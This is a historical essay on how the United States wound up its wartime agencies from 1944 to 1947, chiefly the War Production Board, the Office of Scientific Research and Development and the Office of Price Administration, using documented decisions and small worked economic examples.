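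Herman Somers, who wrote a history of Byrnes's office in 1950, doubted that the military had tried to take over the economy and thought Byrnes kept civilians firmly in charge. Bruce Catton, who defended Nelson in a 1948 book, blamed the military and saw big business as its ally in this dispute. The evidence supports the view that the services and some large contractors had overlapping interests. It gives much weaker support to the idea that protecting market shares caused the delay, because the services had their own reasons and pressed them through official channels.

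### Who held the figures

The armed services used the production that the Board's controls secured, and they also supplied most of the information about whether the controls were still necessary. They wrote the schedules used to judge whether output was falling short. Nelson had left purchasing with them in 1942, and by 1944 this limited what he could know. In June they began reporting contract cut-backs to a joint staff, and they had reported 236 major ones by the end of the year. They did not report contracts that ran out, although the Board thought these affected plants and workers even more. The Board also knew little about subcontracts or what the services would still want after Germany's defeat.

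The Board was willing to give up some of its power early but couldn't show with confidence that this was safe. Some of the uncertainty was nobody's fault. In September 1944 planners expected military requirements to fall by about 40 percent within a year of victory in Europe, but by the end of the year the Board had learned that the 1945 munitions programme would be at least as large as 1944's. The services were right to doubt that summer's optimism about the war, even if their case against small amounts of civilian production was weaker.

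Byrnes could challenge the services' figures more effectively because he had Roosevelt's support. When he set up a board to review army purchasing, the army refused to show military data to civilians. He said he would take the refusal to the president, and the army gave in. In January 1945 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for 40 more tankers after their own survey committee had called the number excessive, and Byrnes's office rejected the request. But he had a staff of only 16 in November 1944 and depended on other agencies for most of his information, so it was easier for him to check particular demands than to estimate for himself what the war still required.

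In April 1945, with Germany close to defeat, the Board openly revived spot authorization, and this time the services did not protest.

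## Closing the War Production Board, 1944 to 1947

On 18 September 1944, soon after Nelson left for China, Roosevelt wrote to the director of the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed every agency's spending and staff. In the letter, quoted in *Postlude to War*, he asked the director to prepare to "liquidate war agencies and reconvert the Government to peace". He wanted to know which agencies to close, where to put any work that ought to continue and how far to cut the government's staff. He expected most of the plans to wait until Japan surrendered, but he wanted them ready.

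Congress gave a similar instruction two weeks later in the War Mobilization and Reconversion Act, reprinted in the Library of Congress' *Title 50.-War, Appendix*. The act replaced Byrnes's office, which existed only by executive order, with a statutory Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion. Its director could give orders to other executive agencies about the move from war to peace. He also had to commission studies of which emergency agencies to simplify, merge or eliminate. The studies were also to help him judge whether agencies that existed only by executive order, such as the War Production Board, should be closed or given a basis in law. The act did not close any agencies, but it set 30 June 1947 as the end date for itself and the new office.

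The act also settled, on paper, much of that summer's argument about civilian production. Agencies had to allow such production whenever it would not take labour, materials or plant needed for the war. They could not keep a company out of it on the grounds that competitors were still busy with war contracts, and they had to reserve part of any allocated material for small plants. These rules did not prevent the near halt that December, probably because an official could still find that the war needed the workers.

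Roosevelt and Congress had now assigned the same study to two offices. Byrnes avoided a quarrel by asking the Budget Bureau to do it for him. The Bureau was a sensible choice because it was permanent and its future did not depend on the war agencies. The German counterattack slowed the work, and in March 1945 the Bureau's director still expected no wholesale reshaping until factories had moved substantially to civilian goods.

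*Postlude to War* describes the Bureau as well prepared when Japan surrendered. The Bureau published that history, so the praise should be discounted somewhat, but the speed of the closures supports it. Within days of the surrender, President Harry Truman appointed a committee of three to advise him on the war agencies. By 20 September he had closed the Office of War Information, the War Refugee Board, the War Manpower Commission and the Office of Economic Stabilization.

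Closing an agency did not always end its work, however. The Labor Department took over the Manpower Commission's employment service. When Truman closed the Foreign Economic Administration, he divided its work among the State, Commerce and Agriculture departments and a government lending corporation, according to HyperWar. The Office of Economic Stabilization, which coordinated wage and price policy, was revived within five months of closing. The archival guide *Records of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion* dates its return to February 1946.

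### August 1945

Germany's surrender in May 1945 brought only a gradual loosening of controls. The War Production Board removed its limits on about 73 types of product and let civilian manufacturers order steel, copper and aluminium for delivery after 1 July, but with no guarantee that they would get any.

The controls came off much faster after Japan's surrender. On 16 August, the day after the announcement, the War Manpower Commission dropped all its controls over labour. Within a week the War Production Board had abolished 210 industrial orders, including those on radios, refrigerators, trucks and photographic film, as New Zealand's Manawatu Standard (1945) reported. By the end of the month it had revoked several hundred orders and given up most of its priorities, and the only metals it still controlled were tin, lead and antimony.

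The Board had also decided to drop the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it divided steel, copper and aluminium among the claimant agencies each quarter. A factory without an allotment could get very little of these metals, so officials could influence most manufacturing through how they divided them.

The plan had been built around military demand, and that demand collapsed. The War Department cancelled 70,848 contracts in August alone. Munitions output that month was about $2.4 billion, although in May officials had scheduled $3.9 billion. A tank plant with no contract had no use for its steel, and the mill could sell it to a tractor maker without asking anyone in Washington. More than 2.5 million workers left war jobs in the month after the surrender. (Officials brought the plan back in 1951, for the Korean War.)

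### Krug wants the Board gone

In 1944 the Board wanted to relax its controls, and the armed services resisted. After Germany's defeat the services still wanted protection for their production. Two civilian agencies, the Office of Price Administration and the War Manpower Commission, now opposed the Board too, because both thought they needed its production controls to do their own jobs.

To see the price office's reason, suppose a clothing company can get enough cotton for 1,000 shirts. Under the price ceilings it earns 10 cents on a plain work shirt and 50 cents on a dress shirt, so it makes dress shirts. A labourer who needs a work shirt can't find one, or buys one illegally for more than the ceiling price. If the price office lowered the ceiling on work shirts, the company would have even less reason to make them. But the Board could reserve some of the cotton for work shirts.

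Julius Krug, the Board's chairman, accepted that some controls were still desirable, particularly on construction. But he argued that another agency should run them, because the Board had authority only over war production. A Senate committee agreed with his remark that a little competition was a good thing. Civilian companies were asking the Board for priorities of their own because materials were still very scarce, and Krug could easily have used their requests as a reason to keep the Board open.

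Krug's senior staff had little to lose from the Board's closing. Time's *Government Swan Song* reported that one vice-chairman was going back to his coffee company in San Francisco and another to the presidency of Owens-Corning Fiberglas. The Board set up an employment service for junior staff and found industry eager to hire them. Krug, who called himself "as obsolete as a machine gun," had an offer from an airline. Baruch's commodity chiefs were in much the same position in 1918 and also went home quickly.

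Observers also disagreed about what peace would bring. Some expected federal spending to fall so sharply that mass unemployment would be the main problem and controls on scarce goods would soon be pointless. Others remembered the inflation of 1919 and thought people with large wartime savings would bid up the price of everything in short supply.

The director of the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion took the question to Truman, who replied to Krug in a letter of 9 August 1945, held by the Truman Library (1945). Truman asked the Board to continue five kinds of work:

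- expanding the production of scarce materials;
- limiting products for which there weren't enough materials;
- controlling inventories to prevent hoarding;
- granting priorities to break bottlenecks;
- allocating scarce materials to low-priced goods.

He wanted each control lifted as soon as it was no longer needed, and he asked the staff to stay on as "good soldiers" until then.

Truman wrote in this letter that Krug himself had suggested keeping some of the controls, yet the Bureau's historians treat it as a decision against Krug. Krug may have changed his mind by August, or Truman may have been tactful. Krug asked to resign on 25 September, and Truman (1945) accepted his resignation effective 3 November, the day the Board closed. Krug may have agreed to run the remaining controls only until somebody else could take them, which would fit both accounts.

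Truman wrote the letter during the war. On 18 August, after the war had ended, *Executive Order 9599* (Truman, 1945) gave the Board the same list and added help for relief shipments and other essential exports. Truman told the Board to lift its controls on business as fast as it could without endangering reconversion or stable prices.

### What Truman abolished and what he transferred

Truman signed the order closing the Board, Executive Order 9638, on 4 October 1945 (Truman Library, *Creating the Civilian Production Administration and Terminating the War Production Board*). He did not need a vote in Congress, because the First War Powers Act still let him move functions between agencies.

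In the first clause of his order, Truman created a Civilian Production Administration and gave it all the Board's functions, powers, records, property and funds, along with all its personnel except the chairman and the other members. He then terminated the Board, which in effect ended only its name, the chairmanship and the members' purely advisory role.

The second clause put an Administrator in charge, at a salary of $12,000 a year, with every power the chairman had held. But the Administrator was less independent, because he had to follow the policies of the director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, whereas the chairman's decisions had been final under Roosevelt's original order.

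Truman stated in the third clause what the powers were now for, repeating his August list almost word for word. The fourth clause let the Administrator end any function when he thought this was in the national interest. It also required him to take steps "from time to time" towards liquidating his agency, but set no date for closing it.

The fifth clause left the practical details to the Budget Bureau's director. Under the sixth, all the Board's existing regulations and orders remained in effect unless they conflicted with the new order or someone with authority changed them. A textile mill that had needed the Board's permission for something would therefore now need the Administration's. The seventh clause amended any earlier executive orders that conflicted with this one, and the eighth set the Board's closing for the end of business on Saturday, 3 November.

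*Postlude to War* reports that the Administration inherited about 60 orders, in fields such as textiles and construction. The Board had revoked several hundred orders in August, so most manufacturers had felt the important change then, and the closure in November was largely a formality for them. It also changed little for companies under the remaining 60 orders, because those orders stayed in force under the Administration.

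The Board had once employed 22,000 people, according to Time magazine. Truman's order transferred the remaining staff but did not specify how many people the new agency would employ. John D. Small, Krug's former chief of staff, became the Administrator, and some of the Board's employees stayed to help him. The Board had been formed in a similar way in January 1942, when it took over the functions and staff of the Office of Production Management, which had absorbed parts of Roosevelt's 1940 defence commission.

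In January 1946, *Executive Order 9673* transferred the functions of the Board's former Office of Production Research and Development from the Civilian Production Administration to a permanent department, Commerce (Truman, 1946). The transfer excluded the winding up of the office's old research work.

### Wartime powers and veterans' housing

In September 1946 the Civilian Production Administration still had enough orders to publish a monthly list of them. The contents page of its *Product & Priorities, Supp. 12* (1946) has headings for limitation orders, conservation orders, rubber orders and others, and for forms that still bore the War Production Board's initials. It also has a heading for "VHP Regulations", which refers to the Veterans' Housing Program, under which the Administration restricted other building so that scarce materials went first to homes for returning veterans.

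Truman did not mention housing when he listed the Administration's purposes in October 1945, but he allowed it to break bottlenecks and limit the use of scarce materials, which was broad enough to cover home building. The armed forces had numbered 12.3 million at their peak, and they sent people home much faster than their commanders had planned. Many of them needed homes while building materials were short.

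The War Finance Corporation had likewise found a new purpose after the First World War, when it lent to farmers. The housing shortage was real and veterans had a strong claim on the government's help, so it would be unfair to call the housing programme an excuse to keep the agency alive. But an agency with a general power to allocate lumber is likely to find a deserving use for that power in almost any year. Officials could begin the housing programme with powers that Congress had granted for the war. If they had needed a new law to direct materials to veterans' homes, Congress could have attached its own limits and end date.

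### The National War Labor Board dissolves itself

Hardly anyone wanted to keep the National War Labor Board. Since January 1942 it had settled disputes between employers and unions and ruled on wage increases. Its success depended heavily on the unions' promise at the start of the war not to strike. That promise expired when Japan surrendered, and the board could no longer take new cases.

The unions had resented the board's limits on wages and now feared losing overtime pay. They wanted to bargain freely again, and employers largely agreed. Until the strikes began, many officials also wanted a return to free bargaining, including the board's members, who had planned only to finish their backlog and close.

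Truman tried to keep the board going for the transition. He asked the unions to accept its decisions and renew the no-strike promise until a conference of labour and management could agree on something better. The unions did not, and a wave of strikes followed. By then the preparations for closure had weakened the board so much that its members told Truman it could not handle the crisis. In October it announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year. The conference met in November but did not agree on a method for settling disputes, so Truman appointed fact-finding boards for the worst ones. These boards had only the authority that the two sides chose to give them.

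Wage controls continued for a time. At the end of 1945, Truman replaced the National War Labor Board with a National Wage Stabilization Board, in an order printed in the Federal Register (1946). The new board was organized in the same way but had a narrower task, which was mainly to deal with wage increases that might lead to higher prices. Since August, employers had been free to raise wages without approval so long as they did not use the increase to justify higher prices or charge the government more.

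The two closures went differently because the agencies' powers had different sources. The power to allocate textiles came from a statute, so Truman could give it to somebody else if Krug's staff left. The labour board's ability to stop strikes came mostly from the unions' consent, which Truman could not transfer to a successor. In this respect the board resembled the War Industries Board of 1918. Wage control rested on a statute, the Stabilization Act of 1942, and survived. The strikes of late 1945 suggest that a quick and popular closure can still be badly timed.

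### The Office of Temporary Controls

Late in 1946, *Executive Order 9801* ended the remaining wage and salary controls, which left the wage board with little to do. Most price controls had also ended by then. On 12 December Truman merged what remained of four agencies into the Office of Temporary Controls. They were the Civilian Production Administration, the Office of Price Administration, the Office of Economic Stabilization and the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which Congress had created partly to plan the end of the others.

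*Executive Order 9809* (Truman Library) gave a single administrator most of the powers of all four agency heads and let him organize the office as he liked within the law. He had more kinds of control than any of the four had held, although there was much less left to control. Truman did not require the receiving agencies to keep all the transferred staff. Anyone they did not need would have to leave the government unless another post could be found under existing law.

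Truman also moved some work to permanent departments. The Treasury took over the settlement of war contracts, and the Federal Trade Commission took the price office's financial reporting division. The wage board closed on 24 February 1947, and most of its remaining functions went to the Labor Department. The department also took over a Steel Commission that the old labour board had created in March 1945. Truman let the commission continue until the Secretary of Labor chose a date to end it, so it outlasted both of the boards above it.

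In an appropriation act of 22 March 1947, Congress then declared that it intended the Office of Temporary Controls to be closed and liquidated by 30 June, the day the 1944 reconversion act was also due to expire. Truman complied a month early. His order of 23 April, the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9841* (1947), distributed the office's work in two stages.

| Work of the Office of Temporary Controls | Recipient | Date in 1947 |
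|---|---|---|
| Rent control | Housing Expediter, a federal housing official | 4 May |
| Price control over rice | Secretary of Agriculture | 4 May |
| Subsidy claims and recovery of overpayments | Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender | 4 May |
| Remaining priority and allocation powers under the Second War Powers Act | Secretary of Commerce | 4 May |
| Claims over property the War Production Board had requisitioned | Secretary of Commerce | 4 May |
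| Premium payments for copper, lead and zinc ores | Secretary of Commerce | 1 June |
| Anything left over, and the final winding up | Secretary of Commerce | 1 June |

Truman's *Executive Order 9842* (1947) transferred lawsuits over the control orders to the Attorney General. As with the earlier transfers, the related records, property and staff were to move with the work. Some files had therefore passed through four agencies since 1942, though no one had repealed the power they concerned. The National Archives lists the Commerce Department as the Board's last successor, serving as liquidator.

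The Office of Temporary Controls ended on 1 June 1947, less than six months after it began and nearly 19 months after the War Production Board closed. Its history is fairly similar to that of the imaginary Copper Office, except that it had far less to hand over to the Commerce Department by 1947. Congress had amended the Second War Powers Act again that year, in the First Decontrol Act.

Truman ended, and did not pass on, the Temporary Controls Administrator's authority to place compulsory orders for products and materials under a section of the National Defense Act of 1916. He could do this by executive order, but only Congress could repeal the section itself.

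## The planned liquidation of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, 1944 to 1947

In June 1945 Truman asked Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, to keep it running after the war. Bush replied that this would be "highly undesirable", and Truman gave way. Julius Krug had also wanted to close the agency he headed, the War Production Board, but Truman gave its powers and staff to a successor that continued to use them. He transferred the research office's powers at the end of 1947 only so that somebody could finish closing it. By then most of its research had ended or had another sponsor.

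### Research in other people's laboratories

The Office grew out of the National Defense Research Committee, an eight-member group Roosevelt approved in June 1940 based on a one-page proposal from Bush. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call the committee's decision to contract out its research radical, since the government then paid for little outside research except in agriculture. They rely heavily on the 1948 official history by Irvin Stewart, the Office's executive secretary, and warn that insiders like him had their own views on science policy to promote.

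By mid-1946 the Office had spent more than $536 million through over 2,500 contracts. At its peak it had about 1,500 people, including volunteers, of whom 850 were full-time paid employees. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which did most of the Office's radar research, employed more than 4,000. Bush could therefore end most of the work without having to find new jobs for the people who did it, many of whom had university or company jobs to go back to.

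According to Stewart, a typical contract described the problem in general terms, left the method to the researchers and required a final report by a fixed date. Contracts often ran for about six months, with an informal understanding that the Office would extend them if the work went well.

Suppose a university chemist is testing insect repellents under a contract that runs out on 31 December 1945, and in October the Office decides not to extend it. The chemist writes the final report, the university lists any inventions and settles its accounts, and in January he is teaching again. The contract ends without anyone having to repeal it, whereas a War Production Board order stayed in force until an official revoked it.

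Office work continued well after the experiments had stopped, because the accounts still had to be settled. The Office aimed to cover its contractors' costs without giving them a profit, and from 1942 it usually paid universities an extra 50 percent of salaries for overheads and companies an extra 100 percent. By November 1945 its auditors had found that it had overpaid about 51 percent of its large contractors, according to the article *Office of Scientific Research and Development* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Office obtained refunds or cut later payments. Contractors also had to report all their inventions before they could settle.

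### Why Bush wanted to close it

In August 1944, Bush sent Roosevelt a programme for terminating the Office, a month before the president told the Budget Bureau to plan for the end of the war agencies. Roosevelt was reluctant, and on 17 November he wrote to Bush praising the Office as a "unique experiment" and asking how the country could keep its benefits in peacetime. The same day, James Conant, the chairman of the National Defense Research Committee, sent his division chiefs a memorandum that ended up in a Budget Bureau file on the Office's "Demobilizing and Liquidation" (notes to Owens, 1994, *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War*). By June 1945, while Japan was still fighting, the army had a 62-page War Department pamphlet on the subject, *Take-over of OSRD contracts* (1945).

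Bush told Congress in May 1945 that the Office did only work that would help win the current war (House Committee on Military Affairs, *Research and Development*, 1945). He thought a permanent research agency should rest on a law, not an executive order, and cover civilian science too. He also thought the war had left the country with a "great scientific deficit", because so many scientists had left basic research to work on weapons.

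Bush's letter to Truman three weeks later was more candid about the practical difficulties. *The Postwar Organization of Science*, a chapter from a history of the National Academy of Sciences published by National Academies Press, quotes it at length. Bush wrote that he had an understanding with Roosevelt and the Appropriations Committee that the Office would close, and that the scientists in its senior posts had volunteered for the war effort only. He considered the conflict-of-interest laws the most important problem. Many of these volunteers came from universities and companies that could receive the Office's contracts, and some old statutes could be read as barring them from serving in any agency that awarded such contracts.

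Officials had applied the rules loosely early in the war, and when they tightened them, the Office lost some of its best-qualified people. John Burchard, who had headed one of its divisions, doubted that it could have functioned at all under the stricter rules. The Office would probably have worked much less well in peacetime, so Bush sacrificed somewhat less by giving it up than it first appears.

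He also disliked large government organizations on principle. In 1947 he complained to a friend about the New Deal's urge for "a great bureaucratic organization controlling everything in sight". But he wanted the government to keep paying for science and scientists to keep their say over the money. His July 1945 report to Truman, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed a permanent foundation to support basic, medical and military research. The president would choose a nine-member board from outside the government, and the board would appoint the foundation's head. Bush hoped the foundation would have the same broad freedom as the Office.

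### The failed stopgap

Congress would need time to create such a foundation, and Bush worried about the interval. "I would not like to see the ball drop between two outfielders," he told the House committee.

The army and navy had been looking for a solution since April 1944. A committee under Charles E. Wilson of the War Production Board recommended that Congress create a permanent Research Board for National Security. Because legislation might be slow, the committee also proposed a temporary board of the same name inside the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress had chartered in 1863 to advise the government. The temporary board was ready by February 1945, with 20 officers, 20 civilians and a first programme estimated to cost $17 million. Time reported that the Secretaries of War and the Navy called it "of supreme importance".

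Supporters of the Academy's temporary board disagreed about how long it should last. Frank Jewett, the Academy's president, expected it to prove the best permanent arrangement. He opposed a new independent agency because it would be "devilishly hard to modify or eliminate" if Congress got the design wrong. The army agreed with him, partly because it feared that an independent agency would weaken its authority over its own weapons. Most of the navy's representatives on Wilson's committee wanted the independent agency, because a future secretary could easily withhold money from a board that depended on the services for funding. Bush accepted the Academy's board as a temporary measure and asked Congress to state in the law that it was temporary.

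The bill before the House in May 1945 would have let Congress pay the Academy directly. As first written, it also barred government accountants from auditing the money. Representative Charles Clason objected that the board would never again have to explain its plans to a legislative committee. Bush agreed that the usual audits should apply but was otherwise content to rely on the board members' good judgment.

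In March 1945 Harold Smith, the director of the Budget Bureau, warned Roosevelt that under the Academy's control the board "would not be responsible to any part of the Government". Roosevelt then barred the services from giving the board any money, and Truman confirmed the ban in June. The Budget Bureau suggested making the members unpaid federal officials, but Jewett refused, partly because this would have brought them under the conflict-of-interest laws that worried Bush.

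In October the services revived the board as a purely advisory body. In December the Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor, ruled that officers could not serve on it, and without them it had no influence over the services' own laboratories. The Academy discharged it on 25 March 1946. Smith seems to have understood the board's purpose well enough, although the Academy's history says the board failed largely because people misunderstood it. Neither president would accept a private body directing weapons research with public money.

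### Closing the Office in stages

Bush went ahead without a civilian successor. The main dates come from the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*.

| Part of the Office | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic research | 31 March 1943 | Army took over the contracts |
| Radiation Laboratory, MIT | 31 December 1945 | Closed; completed projects went to the army and navy |
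| Engineering and Transition Office, which helped get new devices into production | May 1946 | Washington headquarters closed |
| Committee on Medical Research | 20 January 1947 | Closed |
| The Office itself | 31 December 1947 | Closed; the National Military Establishment completed the liquidation |

The Office had largely stopped work long before its legal end. In mid-1946, about 18 months before Truman abolished it, Time reported that it "quietly went out of business". Bush had told Congress that he thought its authority lasted for the war "plus 6 months", but the president still had to issue an order ending it.

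Truman's order of 26 December 1947, *Terminating the Office of Scientific Research and Development* (Truman 1947), closed the office and transferred its remaining staff, contracts, property and powers to the National Military Establishment, which had recently brought the armed services together under one secretary. The wording resembles that of his order closing the War Production Board, except that the Establishment received these powers only "for the purpose of completing the liquidation".

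### The new paymasters

The armed services filled most of the gap. In the summer of 1946 Congress created the Office of Naval Research without opposition, and the War Department set up its own research and development division. The navy told Time that it had signed contracts worth $600,000 with MIT, $350,000 with the University of Chicago and $280,000 with the California Institute of Technology. The services were even paying for work on meteors and plant cells.

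Time magazine put the military's planned research spending at $135 million, or $175 million with the army's atomic programme. The Office's budget peaked at about $167 million in 1945. The services had also paid for their own research during the war, so the planned spending did not simply replace the Office's. Still, the figures show that the government was prepared to keep spending about as much on research as the Office had at its peak.

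A laboratory's future depended on whether anyone still wanted its work. The Radiation Laboratory closed on schedule. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University had developed a fuze that used radio waves to explode a shell near its target. That laboratory gained long-term sponsorship from the navy and still operates.

The Public Health Service took over the Office's unfinished medical contracts for what became the National Institutes of Health. The Service's officials had fought Bush for control of medical research during the war and had always preferred grants to contracts, because a grant let scientists choose their problems and change direction without a fixed schedule. Owens notes that the Institutes largely went back to grants after the war, so they kept the public funding but dropped much of the Office's method.

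Bush's foundation took far longer. Senator Harley Kilgore had been proposing a federal science agency since 1942, at first with power to draft scientists and requisition laboratories for the war. By 1945 he wanted a foundation too, but with a director appointed by the president. Within three weeks of Bush's report, Congress had one bill based on it and another from Kilgore. The dispute was much like the one that had ended the Research Board, over how much control scientists outside the government should have of public money. In 1947 Truman vetoed a bill to create the foundation because he thought it gave the president too little control.

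Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. According to NSF (2023), its first grant was $10,300 to the Institute for Cancer Research. Bush had told Congress that permanent legislation might take 18 months or five years, and the longer guess proved right. In the meantime, the armed services had built the relationships with universities that he had hoped a civilian agency would manage.

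### What lasted

*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) uses data on all the inventions the Office funded to study its long-term effects. The Office's research produced nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents, and ten states received about 90 percent of the money. Gross and Sampat find that the research helped create local clusters of high-technology industry, with more new companies and jobs, and that these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. It also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the Office had supported. Their later work also reports lasting effects on drug development and medical practice, and Gross studies medicine again in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (2025).

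The effect of the Office's funding is difficult to isolate because the Office chose institutions that were already strong, and some of them later received military contracts. Gross and Sampat attribute the persistence mainly to companies and skilled workers gathering where others in their field already were. Even if the Office's spending still affected where engineers worked in 1970, the Office had no residual power, since nobody could start a project on its authority.

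Owens argues that the contracts that let Bush mobilize quickly also defeated his peacetime plans. The Office managed research from Washington, but universities and companies carried it out. Once they knew how to work for the government, any agency with money could hire them, and the arrangements multiplied beyond anyone's control. This also made the Office easy to close, because Bush did not have to dismantle the laboratories, but it meant he could not decide who would pay for them next.

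There is a good case that Bush still gave up real power. As director he reported straight to the president, received money directly from Congress and could develop a weapon whether or not the services wanted it. None of the office's successors had all three of these powers in 1946. But that year the army and navy made him chairman of a new joint committee to coordinate their research. This gave him a say in how the services spent their research money, though the money belonged to them.

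## The fight over ending price control, 1946

The Office of Price Administration stayed open almost 19 months longer than the War Production Board. By late 1945 the army no longer needed most of the steel, so the Board had little left to allocate. But the price office still had inflation to control, because Americans had high incomes and had put off buying things for years, while cars and refrigerators remained scarce.

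The price office also had stronger legal and political support. It had its own statute, which Congress had last extended to 30 June 1946, and it dealt with nearly every household. At its wartime height it set ceilings on more than 80 percent of goods and services and controlled rents in areas where over three-quarters of Americans lived, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Twenty-Second Quarterly Report for the Period Ended May 31, 1947* (1947). Thousands of volunteers helped. At the start of 1947, weeks after most ceilings had ended, it still had more than 15,000 full-time employees. It cut almost 3,000 over the next three months, leaving 12,680, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Twenty-First Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1947* (1947).

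The public seemed to be on the agency's side, at least early in 1946. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, March 1, 1946* (1946) records Robert Hannegan, the Postmaster General and Democratic national chairman, saying that some businessmen were very vocal against price control but that ordinary Americans wanted to keep it. That summer, according to Time, telegrams to the White House ran 50 to 1 in favour of Truman's stand on price control. Both are weak evidence, because Hannegan was giving a politician's impression and people who send telegrams to a president are hardly a representative sample. Earlier in the March meeting, Senator Kenneth McKellar had reported a strong feeling in the Senate that the agency was trying to perpetuate itself, which Truman called "entirely erroneous".

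### Price control without rationing or production controls

The price office had opposed the early end of production controls in 1945. Without those controls, it often had to allow higher prices to get producers to make cheap essentials.

The agency had approved an average of 63 industry-wide price increases a month in the half-year after Japan's surrender. In March 1946 it approved 102, according to the Office of Price Administration's *Seventeenth Quarterly Report for the Period Ended March 31, 1946* (1946). It also raised ceilings for 6,853 individual firms in the first three months of the year. The increases came partly from the loss of production controls and partly from Truman's decision in February to let employers recover many more wage increases through higher prices. The agency was also removing controls on its own initiative, and freed 566 products from them in the seven months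 after the surrender.

The end of most rationing weakened enforcement of the price ceilings too. Under meat rationing, a butcher collected coupons from his customers and passed them on to his supplier to get more meat. If he sold steaks under the counter without taking coupons, he would have trouble restocking. By early 1946 the government rationed only sugar, and a butcher who ignored the ceiling on beef needed only cash to buy more. Chester Bowles, a former head of the price office who now coordinated stabilization policy, told the March cabinet meeting that ending rationing had removed "a strong enforcement arm". Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, said that the big meat packers mostly obeyed the ceilings but that smaller companies ignored them and now handled most of the meat.

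### Congress delays and Truman vetoes

Truman first asked Congress to renew the price control law on 6 September 1945, nearly ten months before it was due to expire. He wanted to spare businesses from spending the spring unsure whether price ceilings would continue. He asked again on 21 January, 22 May, 25 May and 11 June 1946.

On 7 November 1945 the National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to end all price control by 15 February 1946, according to a paper in the Federal Reserve's online archive FRASER. The paper argued against this, noting that the price of coconut had quadrupled about a month after its ceiling was removed. *NAM Launches Offensive to Shatter Price Controls* (Preis 1946) reported that by March 1946 the manufacturers were placing full-page advertisements in 600 newspapers almost every day. Preis wrote for the Militant, a Trotskyist newspaper, and had no sympathy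 for the manufacturers or for Congress.

On 17 April the House of Representatives spent twelve hours adding amendments that weakened the price control law. It then voted 355 to 42 to extend the law for nine months (Preis, *House Demolishes OPA Control; Price-Gougers Get Green Light*, 1946). Before the final vote Adolph Sabath, an elderly Democrat, shouted, "You've murdered O.P.A." (Greymouth Evening Star, *Price Control*, 1946).

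The bill Congress sent Truman extended price control for a full year, but he vetoed it on 29 June. He objected above all to an amendment by Senator Robert Taft, a Republican from Ohio. It would have guaranteed manufacturers their 1941 profit on each product by letting them add every later increase in cost to the 1941 price. Suppose a company sold a washing machine for $50 in 1941 and its costs per machine had since risen by $12. It could have charged at least $62, even if it was already making all the machines it could and its costs were about to fall as output grew. A companion amendment by Senator Kenneth Wherry protected the percentage markups of wholesalers and shops, so the customer would have paid more than the extra $12.

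In his veto message (Truman Library, 1946), Truman predicted that cheap cars would cost at least $225 more and building materials other than lumber about 20 percent more. He also thought the amendment would make ceilings much harder to enforce. Inspectors could easily check a uniform price, but under Taft's formula they would often have to prove what a particular manufacturer had charged in October 1941. Taft called the veto a partisan attack and said Truman had chosen to risk chaos even though the bill would have let him control rents and prevent speculative price increases.

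The two sides disagreed less about the agency's future than this language suggests. In the same message, Truman accepted that nearly all price controls should end within a year and that some other department should run any that had to continue. McKellar's colleagues may have been right about some of the agency's staff, but Truman was not asking for a permanent price office.

The House upheld the veto by a margin of 38 votes. A stopgap extension in the Senate needed unanimous consent, and Senator W. Lee O'Daniel of Texas objected. Price and rent control lapsed at midnight on 30 June.

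### Twenty-five days without ceilings

Truman asked businesses and landlords to keep to the old ceilings voluntarily and the agency's staff to stay at their posts. New York's governor, Thomas Dewey, immediately put a state rent law into effect. Elsewhere many landlords sent notices of rent increases, and tenants in Des Moines complained of increases of 35 percent.

The government's index of 28 basic commodities rose 24.8 percent in the 26 days after 28 June, compared with 13.1 percent in the previous three years. Truman gave these figures in a message (Truman Library, 1946) and attributed only about two points of the increase to the end of government subsidies. The index covered goods before they reached wholesalers, so shoppers didn't feel the full increase at once. Most shops kept their old prices until their old stock ran out.

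Congress passed a second bill, and Truman signed it "with reluctance" on 25 July. It based guaranteed profits on 1940, a less exceptional year than 1941. It also let the agency allow for costs that would fall as output rose and keep uniform ceilings across an industry. These were improvements, but most of the new provisions were about how to end control.

The U.S. Congress' *Extending the effective period of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942* (1946) abolished the Office of Price Administration, effective 30 June 1947. Until then, the agency had to lift price controls on any non-farm product once supply roughly matched demand. By the end of 1946, it also had to lift them on every non-farm product that mattered little to living or business costs. Each month the Secretary of Agriculture had to list the farm products in short supply, and any product he left off lost its price ceiling. He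 could put a product back on the list later, so farmers could not be sure which rules would apply a month ahead.

Congress also created a three-member Price Decontrol Board, with no more than two members from one party. An industry committee could petition the price administrator to lift a ceiling. He had 15 days to agree or explain his refusal. If he refused, the committee could ask for a hearing and, if it lost, appeal to the Board. The administrator also needed the Board's consent to restore a ceiling he had lifted on a nonfarm product. Truman had said he would accept an independent board. The Board at least took some decisions away from an agency that many senators suspected of wanting to survive.

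The Board's first big decision was about meat. Congress had kept meat, milk and grain free of price ceilings until 21 August, after which the ceilings would return if the Board did nothing. To restore them by its own decision, the Board had to find that prices had risen unreasonably, that the product was scarce, and that control was enforceable and in the public interest. It restored ceilings on meat but left dairy products and most grains free. It had found that retail meat prices had risen by 35 to 80 percent, according to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Price Control in U.S*.

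### Why sellers wait

A price ceiling works badly once sellers expect it to end. Suppose a clothing maker has 100 finished suits under a ceiling of $20 each. He thinks he could sell them for $30 each in three months if price control ends. Storing them and waiting for the money would cost him $1 a suit.

If he is sure the ceiling will stay, he sells now, because waiting would only cost him $1 a suit. If he thinks there is an even chance of decontrol, he keeps the suit, because it is then worth $25 on average, or $24 after the cost of waiting. Waiting pays whenever he puts the chance of decontrol above one in ten, because a 10 percent chance of an extra $10 is worth $1, which is what waiting costs.

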